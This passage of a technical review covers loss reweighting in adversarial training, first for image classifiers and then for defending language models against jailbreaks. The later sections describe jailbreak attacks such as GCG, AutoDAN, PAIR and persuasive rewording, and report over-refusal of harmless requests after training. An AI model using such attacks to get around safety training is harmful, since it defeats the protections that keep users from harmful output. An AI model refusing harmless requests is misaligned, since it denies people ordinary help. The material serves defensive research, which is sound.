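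Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, turn this into an algorithm with four steps for each image.

1. Run PGD several times from random starting points, with random step sizes and numbers of steps. The benchmark uses five runs.
2. From each attacked image, take gradient steps that lower the loss until the model gives the correct label.
3. Measure the distance between the attacked image and the point where the label became correct. This estimates the width of the region of error.
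4. Train on the attacked image with the largest distance.

In high dimensions, the width of a region where the model is wrong is only weakly related to the failure rate under random noise. Suppose the model is wrong throughout a box half as wide as the perturbation set in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. The box takes up only $2^{-3072}$ of the set's volume, so random noise practically never lands in it. Correcting the model there can reduce failures under noise only if it also moves the decision boundary elsewhere.

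According to Zhang and colleagues, the widest peak is also the tallest for about 90% of inputs, so AT-PR and PGD training often use similar examples. On CIFAR-10, AT-PR still has 2.5 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and 2.3 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. The random step sizes and numbers of steps could account for part of this difference, because some runs are weaker attacks, but the benchmark doesn't test their effect separately.

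AT-PR takes 160 seconds per pass through the data, more than five times as long as PGD training. KL-PGD takes 27 seconds and has higher accuracy both on clean data and under AutoAttack, with nearly the same robustness to noise.

According to the abstract of the AT-PR paper, the method also harms generalisation less. In the benchmark, AT-PR has a smaller generalisation gap under attack than PGD training in only one of six comparisons. For a wide network on CIFAR-100, the gap is 42.3 points with AT-PR and 46.1 with PGD training. AT-PR has the larger gap in the other five comparisons, which cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

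## Rescaling the loss of each adversarial example

AT-PR changes which attacked image the model trains on. Other methods keep the attacked image and change how much its loss counts:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

Setting all the weights equal gives standard adversarial training. Most of these methods recompute the weights at every step from the model's current outputs, and most give more weight to images that are hard for the model to classify.

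### MART and geometry-aware weights

MART, one of the adversarial methods in the 2025 benchmark, dates from 2020 and weights only part of the loss. As Li and Spratling (2025) explain in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, it penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the original image and for the attacked one. It multiplies this penalty by one minus the model's confidence in the correct label of the original:

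$$\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 30% has 14 times the weight of one whose label gets 95%. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 trained with MART classified 51.3% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the lead shrank from 5.5 points to 2.1, and MART's clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

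In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT), Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues (2020) weight each example's adversarial loss. They observe that networks large enough to memorise every clean training image can hardly reach zero error on attacked images in 100 passes through the data, and that adding parameters helps only a little. They conclude that a network should devote its limited capacity to images near the decision boundary.

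To estimate how near an image is, they run $K$ steps of PGD and count the steps $\kappa$ at which the model still has the right answer. The weight is

$$w=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ now shifts the curve. With $\lambda=0$ and ten steps, the weight is 1.00 for an image that the model misclassifies before the attack, 0.98 at $\kappa=3$, 0.50 at $\kappa=5$ and 0.02 at $\kappa=7$. An image that survives every step has a weight of 0.00005. Training then rescales the weights in each batch so that they add up to one. In their main experiments on overfitting, the first 30 passes use equal weights, because the distance to the boundary means little before the model has learned where to put it.

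The tilted loss uses an example's loss as the measure of its difficulty. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues argue that this measure works less well in adversarial training, because a model trained on the highest-loss perturbations learns to prevent high losses, and the remaining differences in loss are less informative.

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised a wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.0% to 57.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 85.8%. These are medians of five runs. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't defend equally well against every attack.

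### Stronger attacks on GAIRAT

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, modified PGD by multiplying the model's class scores by 10 before computing the loss that the attack maximizes. This doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.8%, the published figure for the end of training, to 43.9%. The same change made the attack weaker against standard adversarial training. The lowest accuracy in their comparison was 46.1% for standard adversarial training and 43.3% for GAIRAT.

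Scaling matters because of how PGD chooses its direction. With class scores $z_k$ and predicted probabilities $p_k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y).$$

The attack pushes towards each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, the closest wrong class 0.8 and the other eight classes zero. Only 22% of the push then goes towards the closest wrong class, and the rest is spread over the other eight. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the closest class's share to 99.7%. GAIRAT gives easy images almost no weight, so training does little to widen the gaps between their scores, which plausibly leads to such flat outputs. Hitaj and colleagues' own explanation for the apparent robustness is that the gradients are too weak for ordinary PGD to follow. Running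 PGD for 200 steps didn't expose the problem.

### Weights from margins and worst-case weights

GAIRAT's reason for unequal weights is limited capacity. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, give a different one: an attacker can choose which images to attack as well as how to alter them. They use the weight

$$w_i=e^{-a\,m_i},$$

where the margin $m_i$ is the probability of the correct label minus that of the likeliest wrong one, and $a$ is a positive constant. They call the weights learnable. The weights do change as the model learns, but the rule that produces them is fixed. Since margins lie between −1 and 1, no image can have more than $e^{2a}$ times the weight of another, which is about 7.4 at $a=1$. A wrong label therefore has limited influence.

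To test this defence, Zeng and colleagues simulated an attacker who picks vulnerable images more often. A standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 53.4% when all images were equally likely targets, but only 19.8% against this attacker. Their weights raised these accuracies to 54.1% and 23.6%.

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, derive the weights from an objective instead of choosing a formula. They use the weights that maximize the weighted loss on the attacked images, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $r$. This gives the tilted loss with $t=1/r$, applied across a data set after the attack has perturbed each image.

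The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The fourth column is the accuracy under PGD on the most vulnerable 30% of classes. The last row is the version of their method with the best AutoAttack result.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Weakest classes, PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.1% | 49.3% | 28.4% | 45.2% |
| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 37.5% | 41.1% |
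| Margin weights | 81.6% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 40.9% |
| Doubly robust | 82.9% | 57.7% | 40.1% | 45.6% |

Tests with AutoAttack confirm that GAIRAT is less robust than standard adversarial training, and show the same for margin weights. The doubly robust method leads standard training by 8.4 points under PGD but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack, and its other two versions score about a point below standard training. The method's 12-point gain on the weakest classes is hard to interpret, because Sow and colleagues measured it only with PGD, which overstates its overall robustness. On other data sets, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 46.3% to 49.1% for photographed house numbers but didn't improve for traffic signs.

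### Weighting whole classes

Adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between classes. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that classified 51.4% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, but only 23.5% in its worst class. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), applies Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's sampling game to classes instead of single images. Each step draws a class $y$ with probability $p_y$, then attacks a random image from that class and trains on it. A share $\gamma$ of the draws is uniform over the $k$ classes, so with ten classes and $\gamma=0.5$, each class gets between 5% and 55% of the draws. Drawing all classes equally often and multiplying each loss by $k\,p_y$ gives the same gradient on average. That version reached 31.0% in the worst class, compared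 with 32.0% for sampling.

| Training | Average under PGD | Worst class under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| Sampling hard images | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| CVaR over classes | 51.7% | 24.4% |
| CFOL | 50.1% | 32.0% |
| Standard, saved at best worst class | 49.1% | 28.6% |
| CFOL, saved at best worst class | 49.4% | 32.6% |

For the first four rows, Pethick and colleagues kept the model from the point in training with the best average accuracy under attack on held-out images. For the last two, they kept the one with the best worst-class accuracy. This choice alone raises the worst-class accuracy of standard training by 5.1 points, more than half of CFOL's gain of 8.5, although standard training then has a lower average accuracy than CFOL.

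CFOL's gain persists under AutoAttack, unlike GAIRAT's. Worst-class accuracy rose from 12.6% to 20.7%, while average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.4%. Over three runs with PGD, worst-class accuracy averaged 20.7% for standard training and 30.8% for CFOL, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 5.2 points. Developers can also choose a milder compromise by adjusting $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, average accuracy was 51.1% and worst-class accuracy was 27.2%.

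Sampling hard images barely helped the worst class, even though it uses almost the same algorithm. One likely reason is that it has to learn tens of thousands of weights instead of ten. Another is that a few wrong labels can dominate a sampler that selects individual hard images, but they hardly change the average loss of a class with 5,000 training images.

The method is less effective with many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, worst-class accuracy rose from 0% to 4%, and average accuracy fell from 28.2% to 25.2%.

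### Lower weights for the highest losses

Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT) uses weights that fall as the loss rises. The method starts from a distribution of random noise $\mu$ and an attack that favours perturbations with a high loss. The attack should draw a perturbation $\delta$ with probability density

$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(\delta)=\frac{\mu(\delta)\,e^{c\,L(\delta)}}{M},\qquad M=\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[e^{c\,L(\delta)}\big],$$

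where $c$ sets how strongly it favours them. Importance weighting is a standard way to use samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. It multiplies each sample by the ratio of the two densities, here $\mu/p_{\mathrm{adv}}=M\,e^{-cL}$. The constant $M$ is the same for every perturbation of an image, so it disappears when the weights of several samples are made to add up to one:

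$$w_k=\frac{e^{-c\,L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-c\,L_j}}.$$

With enough samples, these weights exactly cancel the attack's preference for high-loss perturbations, and the objective is the average loss under noise. This limit follows from the consistency theorem of Andi Zhang and colleagues, who present the weights as a penalty on extreme examples that stops the model from concentrating too much on the worst case. For example, with $c=1$ and losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, the attack draws the perturbations with probabilities of 10%, 11%, 13% and 66%. Multiplying each probability by $e^{-L}$ and rescaling makes all four equal again.

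Only the estimate from a few samples lies between the attack's average loss and the noise average. With one sample per image, the weight is always one, so the expected estimate is the attack's average loss, 1.40. With two samples, the expected estimate is 1.13, and with many it approaches the noise average, 0.675.

The lower bound on robustness behind the method leads to the same objective. Andi Zhang and colleagues write it with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but after the terms cancel, it says that

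$$\Pr[\text{failure under noise}]\le\frac{\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mu}[L(\delta)]}{L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss of any misclassified input. This is Markov's inequality for the mean loss, the case $q=1$ of the bound for the q-norm. It supports training on noise but gives no particular reason to use an attack.

### The algorithm as run

To save time, the experiments draw one perturbation for each of 256 different images, rather than several per image, and replace the weights above with weights computed across the batch. The constant $M$ differs between images, so it no longer cancels. Leaving it out while keeping a large $c$ would concentrate training on the easiest images, so Andi Zhang and colleagues use $c=0.42$ in the attack but 0.001 in the weights.

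At that setting, an image with a loss of 10 gets 99% as much weight as an image with zero loss. If the attack sampled exactly from $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$, the objective would be very close to the average of each image's tilted loss at $t=0.42$. This average lies between the average case and the worst case because of how the attack samples, and the weights have little effect on it.

The attack isn't an exact sampler either. It starts from a random image and takes 100 steps to reduce $0.3\,\|\delta\|^2-0.42\,L$, adding a little random noise at each step. At its step size of 0.3, correct sampling would need noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77, for pixel values from 0 to 1, but the algorithm uses 0.001. It therefore ends close to a point where the two terms balance and the perturbation is 0.7 times the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Correct sampling would have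 been useless, because a coefficient of 0.3 barely restricts the noise. Changing a pixel from black to white would reduce the probability density only to 74% of its peak, so most samples would look like random static.

In practice, PAT is adversarial training with almost equal weights and an attack that penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them.

### Results of PAT and of rescaled PGD training

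The table gives the average chance that a correct prediction stays correct under noise at a scale of 0.2, the largest scale tested. "PGD, rescaled" adds the same kind of weights to PGD training.

| Data and network | PGD | PGD, rescaled | PAT without weights | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 80.0% | 80.6% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
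| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.9% | 47.9% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 59.0% | 62.2% | 64.0% | 67.1% |

PAT beats PGD training in all four settings. It also classifies a larger share of all test images correctly under this noise, calculated as before by multiplying the scores by clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, this share rises from about 26% to 32%. However, PAT protects less against attackers. On CIFAR-10 with the same network, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. Without the weights, PAT's accuracy was 32.2%, so the loss of protection comes from the different attack.

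The comparison includes no model trained on random noise, even though the theory behind PAT leads to exactly that objective. The PGD models also trained with changes of at most 8/255 (about 0.03), far smaller than the noise in this test.

Rescaling improved PGD training in three of the four settings, which Andi Zhang and colleagues describe as consistent gains. But it lowered clean accuracy in three of them, by 4.7 points for the wide network on CIFAR-100. Over all test images, rescaling helped only the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

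Weights that differ by less than 1% are unlikely to cause changes of several points. The paper reports no repeated runs, and one of its other results suggests that chance plays a large part. When Andi Zhang and colleagues added the weights to training with a single-step attack, the wide network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD went from 0% to 42.6%. Single-step training is known to fail suddenly in some runs, so a tiny change in the weights could easily have prevented the failure in one run.

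### Informative examples and wrong labels

The table compares the rules on four attacked images with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0. The margin weights are for the case where each image has only one plausible wrong label.

| Rule | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Doubly robust, $r=1$ | 10%, 11%, 13%, 66% |
| Margin weights, $a=1$ | 12%, 14%, 19%, 55% |
| Standard adversarial training | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
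| PAT's formula, $c=0.42$ | 30%, 29%, 27%, 14% |
| PAT as run, $c=0.001$ | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |

The argument for raising high losses is that easy images are already more robust than they need to be. Li and Spratling measured this on CIFAR-10 with the most robust version of an adversarially trained model. About 20% of the training images could still be attacked successfully within the perturbation limit, and about 5% within a third of it. For about half of the images, the prediction stayed the same even at twice the limit. They argue that adversarial training lowers the total loss by letting some images become more vulnerable. When they added a penalty on the most vulnerable 10% of each batch, accuracy on attacked test images rose, but accuracy on clean images fell somewhat. The penalty acts on the change in the model's scores, so the result supports protecting vulnerable images but not any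 particular weighting of their losses.

The argument for lowering high losses is that an image may be hard because its label is wrong or the network can't fit it. GAIRAT is especially vulnerable to such images because it gives the largest weight to any image that the model misclassifies before the attack, and the GAIRAT paper says that it doesn't consider outliers. The original reason for GAIRAT's weights was limited capacity, but that can also be a reason to give up on images that would take a lot of capacity to fit.

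The experiments with negative tilts showed that scaling down high losses can help when labels are random. PAT adds little evidence for doing this in adversarial training, because its weights are nearly equal. If the labels are reliable, the case for scaling up high losses is stronger, and class-level weights have the best results under strong attacks. Weighting individual images by their loss is risky when labels are unreliable.

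### Weights in networks that fit every example

A more general objection is that the weights on the examples' losses stop mattering once a large network fits all its training data. Byrd and Lipton raised this objection in 2019 for fixed weights, and Zhai and colleagues later extended it to methods that adjust the weights during training.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier that can separate its training data. Let $m$ be the score margin by which it gets an example right. For large margins, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

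$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. This reduction is large when margins are around 5. But training on separable data can keep lowering the loss by making all scores larger, and once margins reach 500, the reduction is less than 1% of the margin. The classifier then ends up with nearly the same boundary as it would without weights.

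The objection depends on the network fitting every example. At a minimum of the weighted loss, the weighted gradients sum to zero. If every example's gradient is zero, this holds for any example weights. But if the network can't lower the loss on some examples without raising it on others, changing the example weights moves the minimum.

Adversarial training is usually in this second situation. Li and Spratling could still successfully attack 20% of the training images, which leaves many images for the weights to influence. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues found that unfitted images become more common as the perturbation limit grows. With a limit of 16/255, even the error on unattacked training images hardly reached zero. CFOL provides more direct evidence, since its weights changed the worst class's accuracy by about ten points over three runs.

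The objection could still apply to adversarial training with a small perturbation limit, a very large network or a long enough run. Adversarial training also tends to overfit: late in training, accuracy on attacked test images falls while the training loss continues to drop. Developers therefore often stop early or keep an earlier version of the model, so the model they use comes from before the weights have lost their effect.

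## Reweighted adversarial training of language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around that training, can still make them comply. In adversarial training against jailbreaks, an attack alters every harmful prompt in a batch. As in adversarial training on images, developers can then either average the losses or give the hardest prompts more weight.

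### Attacking embeddings instead of words

Tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up a prompt, can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, and searching for the most harmful combination of them is slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its tokens. PGD can shift these numbers as it shifts pixels, although the result usually doesn't correspond to real text. They count 20 passes through the model for each attacked prompt, compared with about 2,570 in an earlier method.

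Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows.

1. Take a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful response $\hat y$.
2. Run ten gradient steps that shift the embeddings so as to make $\hat y$ more likely, with a limit on the shift of each token. Call the result $x+\delta$.
3. Train the model to make $y$ more likely and $\hat y$ less likely after the shifted prompt.
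4. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Apart from some cut-offs, the loss on an attacked prompt is

$$L=\ln p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a response. A batch of 64 contains about eight harmful prompts, and the rest are ordinary conversations.

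The second method, CAPO, uses no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$:

$$L=\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad m=\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}-\ln\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

At $\beta=0.25$ the target for $m$ is 2, so the odds of a refusal under attack should be about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. The loss is the squared difference between $m$ and this target, so overshooting also increases it. A prompt with $m=6$ has a loss of 16, while one with $m=0$, where the model is less safe, has a loss of only 4.

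Shifting embeddings during training protects against attacks made of real text. On a model with 2 billion parameters, CAPO reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, from 70% to 17.5%. The same training without the embedding attack reduced it only to 67.5%. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified linear model, it proves an upper bound on the error under input attacks, and this bound falls as training allows larger shifts of the embeddings.

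*MixAT* (2025) adds real text to the training. By default, it rewords the harmful prompts in about half of the batches with persuasive phrasing before shifting their embeddings. In the other batches, it shifts the embeddings of the original prompts.

### From an average to a log-sum-exp

All three methods average the losses of the attacked prompts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average and leave the attack unchanged. Their method, WARDEN, trains on the worst reweighting $q$ of the $n$ attacked prompts in a batch:

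$$\max_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)\le\varepsilon}\Big\{\sum_i q_iL_i-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)\Big\}
=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\ln\frac1n\sum_i e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big\}.$$

Here $u$ again stands for equal weights. The last term is the tilted loss with $t=1/(\lambda+\kappa)$, by the duality behind that loss. With CAT's loss, a prompt's weight is therefore proportional to a power of the odds that the model gives the harmful response instead of the refusal.

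The radius $\varepsilon$ limits how uneven the weights may become. If $\kappa$ were zero, the objective would be the EVaR with a tail fraction of $e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is about 90% at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The penalty $\kappa$ keeps $t$ from rising above $1/\kappa$ and prevents a division by zero when $\lambda=0$. The variable $\lambda$ adjusts the weights until they reach the limit. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $\lambda$ is

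$$\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u),$$

where $w$ are the tilted weights. At the best positive $\lambda$, their divergence from equal weights is exactly $\varepsilon$.

For losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0 with $\varepsilon=\kappa=0.1$, the best $\lambda$ is about 1.8 and the weights are 17%, 18%, 20% and 45%. At these settings, $\varepsilon$ determines the weights unless the losses in a batch are almost equal, with a standard deviation below about 0.045, in which case $\kappa$ does.

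WARDEN computes the weights separately for each batch, so with CAT it compares a harmful prompt with only about seven others.

### Fixed, learned and solved λ

Yiwei Zhang and colleagues compare holding $\lambda$ fixed, learning it by gradient steps alongside the model, and solving for its best value in every batch. The solver first checks the derivative at $\lambda=0$ and keeps $\lambda=0$ if the derivative isn't negative. Otherwise it finds a $\lambda$ at which the derivative is positive and repeatedly halves the interval until it locates the zero. This takes little extra time because it needs only the losses already computed.

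With CAPO on Mistral-7B, average attack success was about 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% when $\lambda$ was learned starting from 5, and 20.6% with the solver.

A fixed $\lambda$ is a poor choice for CAPO because the losses are squares and shrink greatly during training. Suppose two prompts have $m=-10$ and $m=-12$ early on, with losses of 144 and 196. With $\lambda+\kappa=5.1$, the second gets about 27,000 times the weight of the first. Later they might have $m=1.5$ and $m=1$, with losses of 0.25 and 1, and the second then gets only 1.16 times the weight. Training with a fixed $\lambda$ can therefore start close to the worst case and end close to the average. Solving for $\lambda$ keeps the weights equally uneven throughout training.

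Training with a learned $\lambda$ should behave much like training with a fixed one. Each plain gradient step changes $\lambda$ by the learning rate times $\mathrm{KL}(w\|u)-\varepsilon$, and with 64 prompts the divergence can't exceed $\ln 64$, or 4.16. The settings listed for CAPO on Mistral-7B are a learning rate of 0.001 and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Over 360 steps, the number in the original CAPO runs, $\lambda$ can then rise by at most 1.5 and fall by at most 0.04. The 17-point gap between fixed and learned $\lambda$ is therefore surprisingly large. Either training is very sensitive to $\lambda$, or much of the gap comes from chance differences between runs.

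Yiwei Zhang and colleagues also observe that the solver's $\lambda$ falls quickly, and interpret this as a move towards the worst case. But the divergence from equal weights never exceeds $\varepsilon$. A falling $\lambda$ means the losses in a batch have moved closer together, so it takes a smaller $\lambda$ to make the weights as uneven as before.

### Results on four models

The table gives the average success rate of four attacks: direct harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN (which evolves readable jailbreaks) and GCG. The last three columns show how many of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", the model answered. "Equal" is the base method without reweighting.

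| Model and base method | Attacks, equal | Attacks, λ learned | Attacks, λ solved | Harmless, equal | Harmless, λ learned | Harmless, λ solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12% | 38.63% | 20.63% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00% | 5.62% | 5.75% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62% | 19.75% | 12.13% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.50% | 3.88% | 6.25% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
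| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.25% | 0% | – | 97.5% | 100% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.63% | 7.75% | 6.50% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25% | 0% | 4.50% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.13% | 1.25% | – | 90% | 100% | – |

Reweighting lowered attack success in every row except Llama-2 with CAPO, where no attack had succeeded without it. The largest drop was for CAPO on Mistral-7B, which still answered 95% of harmless requests. But on Zephyr-7B, the solved version refused more than half of the harmless requests, and on Llama-3-8B, the learned version stopped every attack but refused 35% of harmless requests. Reweighting applies only to the harmful prompts, so it does not directly discourage refusing harmless ones.

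Reweighting helped most where the base method was weak. On both Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, CAT with equal weights had lower attack success than CAPO with reweighting, so a developer would have gained more by switching from CAPO to CAT than by adding WARDEN to CAPO. The two CAPO baselines may also have been poorly tuned, since Xhonneux and colleagues list CAPO settings only for two smaller models. WARDEN's developers tuned its additional settings for each model.

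The test uses only 40 harmful prompts, so one prompt changes the success rate of most attacks by 2.5 points. The largest gain, on Mistral-7B with CAPO, is too big for this alone to explain. Successful direct requests fell from 27 of 40 to 13, and successful GCG attacks fell from 22 to 11. Most of the CAT gains are only a few points, similar to the differences between two models trained with the same method. For example, the CAT version of Llama-3-8B that its developers released had an attack success rate of 1.25% and answered 85% of harmless requests, while Yiwei Zhang and colleagues' retrained version had an attack success rate of 6.25% and answered all of the harmless requests. The original Llama-3-8B, with no extra defence, had an attack success rate of 5%.

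Yiwei Zhang and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs. In *MixAT*, three models whose training differed only in the random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of 250 harmless requests. Over-refusal can therefore vary widely by chance, although the same models answered between 95% and 97.5% of the 40 simpler requests used in the WARDEN test.

### Close to the average, far from the maximum

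For CAPO on Mistral-7B with $\lambda$ solved for in each batch, attack success was lowest near $\varepsilon=0.1$ and rose at larger $\varepsilon$. Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

A radius of 0.1 is far from the worst case. In a batch of 64 attacked prompts, the hardest prompt can get at most about 9.7% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under equal weights. Putting all the weight on the hardest prompt would require a radius of 4.16. A CAT batch has about eight attacked prompts, so a radius of 0.1 lets the hardest one get up to about 29%.

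Yiwei Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger reweighting concentrates training on too few prompts. This may also explain why attack success with fixed $\lambda$ was 9.5 points higher than for CAPO with equal weights, since the weights under fixed $\lambda$ can be close to the worst case early in training. Heavy reweighting carries another risk with CAPO's loss because it can favour prompts on which the model has overshot its target, and training on them makes refusals less likely.

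WARDEN reweights the prompts but still searches for the worst shift of each prompt's embeddings, so even with equal weights it trains on the worst case over perturbations. The tests don't include a loss that takes only the maximum over prompts, and the results for different radii come from one model and one base method.

### Attacks outside the WARDEN tests

Yiwei Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks, and their four attacks exclude those that CAT defends against worst. *MixAT* also tested PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the attack succeeds. Against a CAT version of Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded on 70% of prompts, compared with 7.5% for GCG and none for AutoDAN.

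*MixAT* also reports the share of prompts on which at least one of its attacks succeeds. For Zephyr-7B, this share was 67.5% after training with CAT and 15% after training with MixAT. For Llama-3-8B, it was 82.5% with CAT and 25% with MixAT. Changing the training attacks therefore protected the models much better by this stricter measure, and nobody has shown that reweighting can do the same.

The set of 40 prompts also gives a rough estimate of this measure. On 240 prompts, without GCG, the share for a CAT version of Zephyr-7B fell from 70% to 56.2% and the share for MixAT rose from 0% to 6.7%, though MixAT was still far more robust.

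The four models in the WARDEN tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yiwei Zhang and colleagues leave larger models and a wider range of attacks to future work.

### Training on the worst task

Other researchers give more weight to whole tasks. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, train a model on several sets of preference data, each consisting of pairs of responses with one marked as better. The sets cover different tasks, such as coding and general helpfulness. Simply minimising the largest task loss would favour a task that is hard for any model, so they first train a specialist model $\theta_i$ on each data set $D_i$. They then train one general model to close its largest gap to a specialist:

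$$\min_\theta\max_i\frac1{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\big(0,\;L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z)\big).$$

Examples on which the general model already matches the specialist contribute nothing. The comparison also reduces the influence of wrong labels, as long as the specialist hasn't memorised them, because both models then have a high loss on them.

Corrado and colleagues originally wanted to average the gaps over each task and then set negative averages to zero, but small batches would have given biased gradients. With gaps of 1 and −1 on two examples, the average gap is zero, while the formula above gives 0.5. They accept this higher value because random batches can estimate it without bias.

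One version of the algorithm draws examples equally from all tasks and reweights their losses. The other draws more from the tasks with the largest gaps, much as Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's sampler does for single examples. The table gives average benchmark scores for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.08% | 31.85% |
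| All data pooled | 35.14% | 49.37% |
| Equal sampling from each task | 35.47% | 53.21% |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 39.43% | 50.51% |
| Largest gap, reweighted | 41.75% | 53.50% |
| Largest gap, resampled | 40.19% | 53.81% |

Adaptive weights scored 6.3 points higher than equal sampling on helpfulness and coding. On helpfulness and harmlessness, equal sampling gave nearly the same result and didn't require training specialists. The first result is some of the stronger evidence for worst-group training of language models, because the gain didn't lower average performance. Weights on a few tasks are also easier to estimate than weights on individual prompts, as with CFOL's weights on image classes.

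*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to reasoning problems. It groups prompts by difficulty and trains on the worst reweighting of the groups, so the many easy prompts don't dominate the average.

### Rephrased questions, changing preferences and low rewards

A model can also fail on a harmless request because of its wording. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) found that rephrasing a request could halve the quality score of a model's response. They train the model against artificial paraphrases, made by shifting its internal numbers as far as possible while keeping the loss on the correct response within a set distance of its original value. They chose large shifts because the worst paraphrases tended to lie further from the original request, although the correlation was only 0.36.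 On 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, the method raised the win rate for the worst wording by 0.5 to 4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

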